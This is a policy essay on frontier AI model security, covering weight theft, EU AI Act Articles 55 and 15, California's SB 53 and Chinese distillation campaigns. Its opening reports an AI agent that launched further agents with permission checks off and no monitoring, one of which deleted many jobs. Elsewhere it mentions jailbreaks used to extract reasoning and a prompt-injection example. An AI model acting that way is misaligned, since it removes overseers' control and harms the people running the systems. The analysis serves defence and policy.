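The August report gives examples of what access can reveal. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by the time of the report. In a separate incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start further agents with permission checks switched off and no monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs.

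Anthropic believes that the agent made a mistake while cleaning up its own work, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents. Nothing suggests that the weights were at risk. But an outside assessor could not have discovered the gap, and the company's own monitoring did not detect it until the jobs disappeared.

### No confirmed theft

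The International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked online in 2023, but Meta was already sharing them with outside researchers, so the leak did not require a breach of Meta's systems.

The nearest thing to a later case came in April 2026, when Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to its API and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The access had begun several weeks earlier, and Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of finding out. The coverage of the December reviews warns about what a thief could do but does not report a successful theft.

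A disgruntled employee or a hacktivist would probably publish stolen weights, and a criminal would try to sell them. Years without any such leak from a closed frontier model are decent evidence that these people have mostly failed or not tried. They are much weaker evidence about states, because an intelligence service would keep its copy secret, the original files would still be in place, and a developer that discovered the theft would have commercial reasons not to announce it. RAND's national security experts also knew of many state attacks that had stayed secret.

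Developers can improve their own chances of detecting attempts to steal model weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans included planting fake weights on its systems to expose anyone who accessed them. Catching a thief this way would give the company good private evidence of an attempt, and unless the law required disclosure, the company could decide whether to tell anyone else.

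## Laws that separate model security from application security

In the European Union, a developer that discovers a theft of its weights may have to report it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, gives signatories five days to make a first report about stolen weights. The AI Act covers attacks on applications in a separate article, which applies to different companies and takes effect later.

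### Articles 55 and 15

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind the bank's assistant, can do many kinds of task. Systemic risk means, roughly, that the model is capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing.

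The article's one-line security clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which helps to interpret the article but is not binding, lists the risks as accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks and theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets.

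The European Commission's *Article 15* applies to AI systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring or credit assessment, or because they are safety components in products such as medical devices. These systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must deal with poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. OWASP's Top 10 and NIST's taxonomy cover many of the same problems.

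| | Article 55 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The most capable general-purpose models and the machines that hold them | AI systems with a high-risk use |
| Who must comply | The model's provider, normally its developer | The system's provider, normally the company that built it |
| Required security | "Adequate" | "Appropriate" |
| Start date | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |

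Article 15 does little about the theft of model weights, because copying a model does not change its use, outputs or performance. The reference to confidentiality attacks might cover reconstructing a model from its answers, but the Act does not define the term. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues analysed Articles 15 and 55 and concluded that robustness and cybersecurity require resilience against performance disruptions. This reading fits Article 15 better than Article 55, since theft does not disrupt the model's performance for its owner.

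Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the government wants to turn into a global standard, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Article 15's general wording would still cover an attack like the one in the payment reference, because the record thief is an unauthorised third party who changes what the system does. It is less clear whether it covers a customer who talks an assistant into waiving a fee, since the bank has authorised that customer to use it.

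Neither article specifies how strong the security must be. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level and the other article an "adequate" one, which is no more precise. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) criticises "appropriate" as weaker than "state of the art" and inconsistent with other EU security laws, but adds that this matters less because those laws cover the same systems.

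Most high-risk duties, including Article 15, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force six days before that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that businesses needed more time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are still unfinished. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows no delay for general-purpose models, so the AI Office could enforce Article 55 at least 16 months before anyone has to comply with Article 15.

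The AI Office supervises compliance with Article 55, while national authorities generally supervise compliance with Article 15. The Omnibus narrowed this split by giving the AI Office power over certain systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. A bank that builds on another company's model would still normally answer to a different authority than the model's developer does.

### How the code of practice dropped SL3

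Until European standards are ready, developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The Commission released the final code on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety and security chapter might shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide.

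An earlier version, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), used RAND's scale. It would have committed signatories to stopping well-resourced attackers below the level of a state, including human and AI insiders. Signatories would have had to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and, where the accompanying measures specified, higher goals such as SL4 or SL5. The draft also covered algorithmic insights, training data and training code.

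METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows how a developer might have written this into its own policy. The imaginary developer promises to reach SL3 before developing a model that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and SL4 or higher before developing one that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. METR noted that the security measures for SL4 and above did not exist yet, so a developer that kept this promise might have had to stop and wait for them.

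The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for each signatory to set a security goal specifying the attackers it intends to stop, but does not require a particular security level. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and must account for the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models.

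The code's outsiders and insiders resemble SL3's attackers, but RAND also specified those attackers' resources. A developer could write a goal that covers only a lone hacker and a careless employee, and claim to have included both groups. SL3 would require it to plan for ten experienced professionals with $1 million. The AI Office might reject the weaker goal as inadequate, but the code contains no number to support that argument.

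The code refers to states only implicitly, as attackers a developer might expect. After the security reviews of December 2026, a frontier developer would find it hard to claim that it didn't expect them. A signatory that left states out of its security goal would still have to show that the systemic risk from theft is acceptable before proceeding with a model. If it admits that a state could steal its weights, it would have to argue that such a theft is unlikely enough or would do little enough harm. The final code could be stricter than SL3 about theft by states if the AI Office insists on that argument.

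Before selling a model, a signatory to the code must send the AI Office a report that explains, among other things, how far its security matches relevant international standards or other guidance. RAND's report remains in the code as the only example of such standards or guidance, and signatories do not have to claim a RAND level. The code's security commitment and its accompanying measures cite neither OWASP nor NIST's control catalogue.

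Developers must give the AI Office the report without redactions, unless a national security law requires some. That exception might matter for American developers if their government classified details of their defences. Otherwise, the Office could see the kind of caveats that Anthropic redacted from its public risk report, while other readers get a summary at most.

#### What signatories must do

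The code's appendix of security measures draws on several of RAND's levels but leaves out their numbers. Signatories keep a register of every place where they store weights, encrypt stored copies, and check at least every six months who has access. They also harden the interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting output. Unlike RAND, Samwald and colleagues let the developer set the amounts.

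The code lists confidential computing, a central part of SL4, with the qualification "as appropriate". It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could reasonably obtain access to the weights or to the systems that protect them, while RAND's SL3 calls for checks on all employees. A signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, much as RAND allows. The signatory needs regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which it judges for itself, at least at first.

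Developers must also guard against threats other than theft by people, by isolating models that might copy their own weights out and checking training data for signs of tampering. Both halves of the law therefore cover data poisoning, one as sabotage of the developer's model and the other as an attack on a high-risk system. Recital 115 treats the circumvention of safety measures as a cybersecurity matter, but in the code Samwald and colleagues place jailbreaks under the measures that make a model behave safely rather than under security.

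The final security measures also omit algorithmic insights, although Recital 115 lists algorithms among the things worth securing. A signatory could protect every copy of its weights and still leave its most valuable research ideas on an ordinary office network. Developers have a commercial reason to protect those ideas anyway, which may be why the drafters left them out, but the public also has an interest in who can build the next model.

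The code exempts a model from the security commitment if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. As downloadable models improve, a developer's older models will become exempt. The word "inferior" leaves some doubt about a model that is worse than the free one at most things but better at virology. The safest reading would require the free model to be at least as good at everything dangerous. Article 55 has no equivalent exemption.

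### Unfinished standards for Article 15

No comparable code exists for Article 15. Companies can instead follow harmonised standards, which are voluntary. Following them gives a company a presumption of conformity, so it counts as complying unless someone shows otherwise. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards for the AI Act. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 25 pieces of work in progress and 15 published standards, including international ones that Europe had adopted.

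*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes prEN 18229-2, the draft standard for accuracy and robustness, two of Article 15's three subjects. The draft is meant to explain how to choose and check accuracy measures and what to document. European standards usually avoid hard value judgements, so this one is unlikely to settle how many mistakes a credit-assessment system may make. If the committee handles cybersecurity, the third subject, in the same way, companies will learn how to test for poisoned data but not how determined an attacker their defences must withstand. RAND's classes of attacker could help specify that, although RAND did not design its scores for poisoning.

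The existing robustness standards also suit older kinds of AI best. *Lost in Vagueness* finds that they deal almost exclusively with neural networks, treat all neural networks as alike, and barely cover generative and general-purpose models. A company that builds a high-risk system on a language model would therefore get little help from the standards.

Some companies will be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of products that contain software. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a high-risk system that falls under that law and meets its essential security requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements too. The manufacturer must also show in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires, so the paper's term "substitution"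 is slightly too strong. The arrangement treats the security of an AI application as part of ordinary product security, whereas nothing similar connects Article 55 to the Cyber Resilience Act.

### California and the Pentagon

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers only the developer's side. It requires large frontier developers, which BillTrack50 describes as those with annual revenues above $500 million, to publish and implement a safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, it took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty under it (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025).

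The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). "Unreleased" weights presumably include those of models sold through an API, because customers receive the model's outputs but not the weights.

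SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security. A developer that honestly described SL2 security, and maintained it, could comply. The law has an advantage over the EU's approach because anyone can read the description, compare it with a rival's and ask why it is weaker. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a developer's framework must also cover the use of third parties to assess how well safeguards against catastrophic risk work. A developer can satisfy this requirement without publishing a RAND rating.

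The two laws differ most in what developers must report after a theft. SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state, but stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or injury. If an intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer would probably not have to report it in California. The EU code requires a report of the theft itself, and a signatory that only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved must also report within five days.

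Section 1513 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 covers both model security and application security. It directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address insider threats, poisoned data and other supply-chain threats, tampering, and the theft of AI systems, with stronger protection where theft or tampering would do more harm to national security. It must also build on existing guidance, including NIST's.

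The Pentagon can put requirements for both model security and application security into one contract. It has good reason to, since it would suffer if an adversary stole or misled its model. The bank has far less bargaining power over a frontier developer, but it might still benefit indirectly if the developer keeps both buyers' models on the same machines.

### Which duties reach the bank

Suppose the bank operates in the EU. Its assistant explains failed payments and freezes cards, and neither is on the AI Act's list of high-risk purposes, so Article 15 would not apply to the assistant even after December 2027. If the payment reference made the assistant email a customer's account history to the record thief, the bank would not have broken Article 15, the Act's main rule against that kind of attack.

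The bank would still have to comply with other laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the bank to secure personal data, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems and suppliers. These duties apply whether the thief gets in through an assistant or with a stolen password.

The bank's legal position changes if it also lets the assistant assess customers for loans. Credit assessment is a high-risk use, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists it among the uses whose duties have been postponed. The bank would be the system's provider because it built the system and put it into service under its own name, so it would have to comply with Article 15 from 2 December 2027. If the bank bought a finished credit tool from a specialist company, that company would normally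 be the provider instead.

As a provider, the bank would have to guard against poisoned training data that it has never seen. The developer must give companies that build on its model some technical documentation, but its detailed security report goes to the AI Office, not to the bank. The bank can test the model's answers, limit what the system may do, and ask the developer questions, but it can't inspect the training data. A hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances could easily pass the bank's tests.

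The developer's own duties concern systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, which are much larger harms than the leak of one customer's account history. Samwald and colleagues state that the code's safety and security chapter covers models and "not AI systems", although developers must consider the software that others will foreseeably build around a model to assess these risks. The developer has to protect the weights from theft, but neither Article 55 nor the code makes it responsible for the bank's database permissions.

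Some losses fall outside both articles. If the bank downloads a free model and trains it further on customer records, it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 55 would not require the bank to protect the resulting weights, and Article 15 would apply only if the use were high-risk. Data protection law would matter if a thief could recover customers' records from the stolen weights, but the AI Act would probably impose no further duties.

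A leaked API key is the other awkward case. The AI Act does not require the bank to protect the key for the developer's sake. The developer must guard against unauthorised access and theft, but the code's appendix has no measure specifically against distillation. The nearest one limits the output of interfaces that can reach the weights, to stop the weights from leaking. That would do little against a thief who collects ordinary answers through the bank's account, so the developer would have to rely mainly on its own monitoring and on any terms about lost keys in its contract with the bank.

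## Distillation campaigns against US models

An attacker who wants a frontier model's answers can open thousands of accounts, which works as well as using a customer's leaked API key. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American developers since at least late 2024. The campaigns they describe did not require copying the developers' model weights.

### What the agencies allege

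The NSA, CISA and the FBI have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and using them to train their own models. The agencies made the accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Moonshot, for example, allegedly used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

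The companies sent some requests directly to the developers' APIs and others through cloud providers that host the models. They also used aggregators, which offer many developers' models over one connection and hide details about the user, and "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that pass on requests from places the developers refuse to serve. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. If a developer blocked one route, software switched to another. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, adds that central systems chose a route for each request based on which services were available and had quota left.

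One frequent target was the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Developers restrict access to it because it shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say that DeepSeek used jailbreaks to make models write out their reasoning step by step, and that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

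The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. Billions of tokens is a small amount by the standards of training. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. The agencies' claim could still be true, because developers mostly use distilled answers late in training, when a little good material can improve a model a lot. But the companies must still have paid for the long first stage of training themselves.

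The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. They also say the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that this is an inference, and a weaker claim than saying the state directed the campaigns.

### What the developers have published

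Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Two days after the agencies' advisory, it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers distillation alongside cyberattacks, fraud and other misuse. The only misuse case in that report that involved Anthropic's strongest models was a distillation case.

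By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). At the campaign's peak, they made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts (The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). If Anthropic has attributed the traffic correctly, the agencies' figure of "millions" for six companies over almost two years looks like a considerable understatement.

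Other developers have disclosed less. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. According to ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation*, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to ban accounts it suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was among the companies the two investigated.

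All these developers have a commercial reason to present a rival's progress as copying. But they also hold the account records, and three agencies with their own sources reached a similar conclusion about several of the same companies. The claim that large campaigns took place is therefore much better supported than any estimate of how much they improved a Chinese model.

### Where legitimate distillation ends

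China's Ministry of Commerce responded the day after the advisory. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry considers distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It accused the United States of double standards and of trying to preserve a monopoly. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also offered to discuss the matter.

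Both sides agree that distillation can be legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios praised this use but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American technology (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

Scale alone can't distinguish illicit distillation from ordinary use, since a large bank might send a developer millions of requests a month. A better test is whether the developer gave permission. The ministry's comparison with American companies is weak on this point, because a Chinese developer that publishes its weights under an open licence has usually agreed in advance to a great deal of reuse. By the same test, the agencies shouldn't have included gpt-oss-20b in the advisory's list of models Moonshot distilled, because OpenAI gives that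 model's weights away.

The ministry's point about legal basis is stronger. The agencies describe the access as a violation of the developers' terms of use, and breaking a contract is not the same as theft. Using stolen credit cards and API keys does involve theft, while a company that pays for its accounts but lies about its identity falls somewhere between breach of contract and theft.

American developers are also in an awkward position to complain about distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. ChannelNews adds that OpenAI has raised the issue of xAI, an American company, using model outputs. This makes it harder to persuade other countries to treat distillation as theft, though the campaigns are no less of a security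 problem.

The argument for government involvement depends less on who owns the model's answers. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the United States has its own interest in keeping these capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. Anthropic worries that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That seems right, because some safeguards, such as filters and account bans, are outside the model and never appear in its answers. A distiller can also discard the model's refusals. RAND worried about stolen weights for much the same reason.

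### Why a limit on each account does little

RAND lists both distillation and model extraction among its attack vectors. Successful extraction would give the thief the original weights, whereas distillation produces a model that imitates the original but has different weights. The agencies describe distillation, although they write of "extracting" capabilities. The dispute among RAND's experts over whether extraction is easy or infeasible therefore has little bearing on these campaigns.

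To counter such attacks, RAND suggests limiting queries per credential at SL3 and altering the model's outputs at SL4. It considers these measures less reliable than its other recommendations. OWASP covers copying a model through queries under Unbounded Consumption, along with runaway costs, and recommends quotas and rate limits.

A quota barely delays a thief with many accounts, and tightening it helps little. Suppose a developer allows each account 1,000 requests a day because honest programmers who use coding agents need that many. A thief with 3,500 accounts could collect 30 million answers in nine days. Halving the limit would halve the honest programmers' allowance, and the thief could still finish in 17 days, or in nine with another 3,500 accounts.

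The real campaigns would have fitted under this limit. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged fewer than 860 exchanges per account per day at its peak. The accounts in the February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each over their lifetimes. Some accounts must have been busier than average, but a distiller could easily use software to spread the load evenly.

Linking the accounts works much better. If payment details showed that the 3,500 accounts belonged to 35 groups of 100, the developer could apply the limit of 1,000 to each group. The thief would then get 35,000 answers a day and need more than two years. The agencies therefore advise developers to compare timing and behaviour across accounts. They also suggest looking for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately and subscriptions used far more heavily than expected for their price.

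OWASP's focus on costs helps mainly when the thief uses someone else's key. If the bank's key leaked, a spending alert would warn the bank, and a spending cap would limit how many answers the thief could collect. Distillers who pay for their own accounts don't raise this alarm, so a developer that watches only for runaway bills would take them for legitimate customers.

### Who can see the traffic

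Detection is also difficult because no single company sees a whole campaign. For example, a distiller could send a third of its requests directly to the developer, a third through a cloud host and a third through an aggregator.

For the direct requests, the developer knows the account names, payment details and prompts. For those sent through the cloud host, the host knows who is paying but may have promised not to read the prompts, and the developer may never learn the customer's name. The aggregator knows its own customers, but to the developer it may look like one very large account that mixes the distiller's requests with everyone else's. If the distiller uses a transfer station, even the aggregator may not know who is sending the requests. When a campaign also targets a second developer's models, neither developer sees the requests sent to the other.

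The agencies therefore want developers, cloud providers and aggregators to compare what they see. SecureWorld points out that competing companies have no established way to do this, and that the agencies do not say who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have. In an April memo, the White House had already promised to share information and help companies coordinate. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also covered the memo. Lawfare was "underwhelmed" by the specific actions in it. If companies do compare what they see, a customer such as the bank would want to know whether another AI company's security team might read its customers' questions.

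Some distillation would go undetected even with perfect information sharing. Anthropic says that proxy services secretly save their users' conversations with American models and sell the transcripts to AI companies. It also says that some Chinese companies secretly sent their own users' requests to Claude and trained on the replies. In both cases the questions come from real people, so they lack the repetition that reveals questions written for training. The conversations look normal, so the developer would have to recognise the proxy.

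This practice harms users as well as developers. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own models' conversations with users into Claude, and that some contained sensitive information from individuals and major multinational companies. A bank clerk who used a cheap reseller to summarise a customer's file could similarly expose the customer if the reseller sold the transcript. Under OWASP's guidance, the sale would count as sensitive information disclosure, while the developer would treat it as distillation. Stopping staff from using unapproved services would help with both problems, although the bank would probably do it only to prevent disclosure.

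### Secretly worse answers

The agencies also advise developers to alter their answers to suspected distillers, which is close to RAND's suggestion for SL4. According to SecureWorld, this could mean shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a change of style. The aim is to make the answers less useful for training. Developers shouldn't tell the suspects about the changes, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account.

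The agencies say that the companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect defensive countermeasures, so the secrecy may not last. A distiller could send the same hard questions through two accounts and drop whichever account gave the weaker answers. Subtle changes are harder to detect this way, but they probably do less damage to the student model.

Honest customers could also get worse answers by mistake. Suppose a developer has a million honest accounts that use its models heavily, and its detector wrongly flags one in 200. The developer would quietly give 5,000 customers worse answers, more than the number of accounts Anthropic reported at the peak of the Alibaba campaign. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but a developer would first have to recognise which accounts belong to them.

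The bank could be among the 5,000. Its assistant might start to give shallow answers about disputed payments, and the bank's engineers would look for a fault in their own software because nobody had told them about the change. In application security, this is a loss of integrity, and the developer would have caused it on purpose. A contract could require the developer to warn verified business customers before altering their answers, though distillers would then try harder to pass as verified businesses.

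### Giving away less in each answer

In October, Anthropic reported better results from limiting what all these accounts could collect. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same size of reduction.

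OWASP's advice to withhold the probabilities behind each word also reduces what a thief learns from an answer. Both measures therefore work however many accounts the thief has, and without the need to identify who is a thief. However, honest users may lose information they could have used to check the model's work.

Anthropic calls its evidence early, and it can measure only the distillers it has found. Some may have moved to routes it doesn't monitor or to another developer's models. The range of 90% to 99% is also wide. If the reduction applied equally to exchanges, a 90% cut would shrink a campaign of 151 million exchanges to about 15 million, which is close to the total that worried Anthropic in February. A 99% cut would shrink it to about 1.5 million.

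Final answers remain available because customers pay for them. A student model can learn a good deal from finished code or a well-argued legal memo without a record of how the teacher model produced it.

### Capability without the weights

Most of RAND's safeguards do not address distillation. Armed guards, confidential computing and isolated networks protect the weights from theft, but a distillation campaign does not require stealing them. The attacker trains another model on answers obtained through the developer's customer interface, often by paying for access.

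Even limits on outgoing data give little protection against distillation, because useful answers take up much less space than weights. RAND's SL4 example allows 50 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need 20 years to take a one-terabyte model. But ten billion tokens of answers take up only about 40 gigabytes as plain text, so a distiller could collect them in under ten months. The limit would also be far too strict for a popular commercial service, which may send its customers that much text in a day.

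A developer can prevent outsiders from distilling a model by not selling access to it, as Anthropic has done with Model 2. SL5 would have the same effect because of its isolated network. Either approach protects the developer's best model only until the developer releases a similar one, and most developers need the revenue from selling access.

Application security guidance does cover the customer's side of the interface, but it is mainly for organisations like the bank, which lose very little when somebody distils a model they rent. OWASP's measures against excessive use suit an application owner who is worried about an outage or a large bill. They give a frontier developer no way to judge whether it has done enough to stop a company with thousands of accounts from distilling its model.

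To make that judgement, a developer would need to know how much of its model's ability a student model gains from a given number of answers. It could find out by distilling its own model into students trained on one million, ten million and a hundred million answers, then testing each for dangerous skills. If ten million answers were enough to pass on a skill that requires strong weight security, the developer should guard against the collection of ten million answers as seriously as it guards against theft of the weights. RAND's classes of attacker could help estimate how many answers an attacker could collect if they also specified how many accounts each class could open and how long it could keep them.

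## Model leaks through customers and outside partners

Distillation copies what a model can do without copying its files, but model files have also leaked. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's LLaMA, in March 2023, and one from the French developer Mistral, in January 2024. Both leaked because somebody passed on one of the copies the developer had given to people it chose, not because of a break-in at the developer.

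### LLaMA and Mistral

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. It wanted outside researchers to study the model's flaws, which is much easier with the weights than through an API. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Meta approved researchers case by case and let them download the full model. In early March, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum. The files then spread by BitTorrent, where downloaders also share pieces of the files with each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

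The size of LLaMA's weights did not protect them, although RAND expects size to slow a thief. The largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but Meta itself had set up the download. If the leaker had permission to take a copy, downloading it would not have set off an alarm.

Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and defended its strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public but accessible to every malicious actor who looked for it.

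In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta, arguing that it should have expected the leak. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered an API or a sandbox, a restricted environment on Meta's own machines. Their evidence of harm was fairly thin. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and the model would write a message from a pretend son asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. But the sandbox question was a good one, because researchers could have run many of their experiments there without holding a copy of the model.

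The Mistral leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder, early testers found that it equalled or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it.

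Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mensch called it an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", which suggests that the terms were loose. VentureBeat reports that he apparently did not demand the files' removal, and instead commented that the poster "might consider attribution". Mensch could joke about the leak because the model was old and Mistral had better ones.

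The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can distinguish one customer's copy from another's. Mistral may have used it to identify the source. A watermark could deter an employee tempted to post a model online, but it would do little to deter one who wanted to sell a copy to an intelligence service, because the developer has to see the leaked copy to read the mark.

### When someone else holds the weights

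Few developers now share their best weights with outsiders as casually as Meta and Mistral did, but weights still end up on other organisations' machines.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who loses most if they leak |
|---|---|---|
| A developer gives copies to selected researchers or customers | The recipients | The developer and, if the model is dangerous, the public |
| A developer runs its model in a cloud | The cloud provider's machines | The same |
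| A developer's model runs on a customer's own machines | The customer | The same, and the customer loses comparatively little |
| A company trains an open model further on private data, using a hosting firm | The hosting firm | The company and the people in its data |

Demand for the third arrangement is growing. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that some customers insist on running frontier models on infrastructure they control, including sovereign clouds, which stay within one country's legal borders. The bank might want this so that its customers' records never leave its own data centre.

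The bank would then be protecting the developer's weights as well as its own records, and thieves seeking either could attack the same machines. It would have good reasons to protect the records but less reason to protect the weights, because its assistant would keep working if someone copied them. Unless the contract made the bank pay for a leak of the weights, it would probably spend too little on preventing one.

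Neither tradition gives the bank much help with leaks through customers and outside partners. RAND lists on-premises deployment, in which a model runs on the customer's machines, as one of its five environments for weights, but its measures are for AI organisations themselves. OWASP's Supply Chain entry covers models that arrive with flaws or hidden tampering, so a security team that followed it would inspect incoming models but would need different safeguards to stop a sound model from leaking.

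### Mythos and the contractor

Keeping the weights in-house and giving partners access through an interface limits the damage from a leak, as Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows. In April 2026, Anthropic offered the model to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations to help them find weaknesses in their own systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that members of a private online forum gained access to it on the day of the announcement. This seems to be the incident described earlier, in which contractors misused a key to Anthropic's API.

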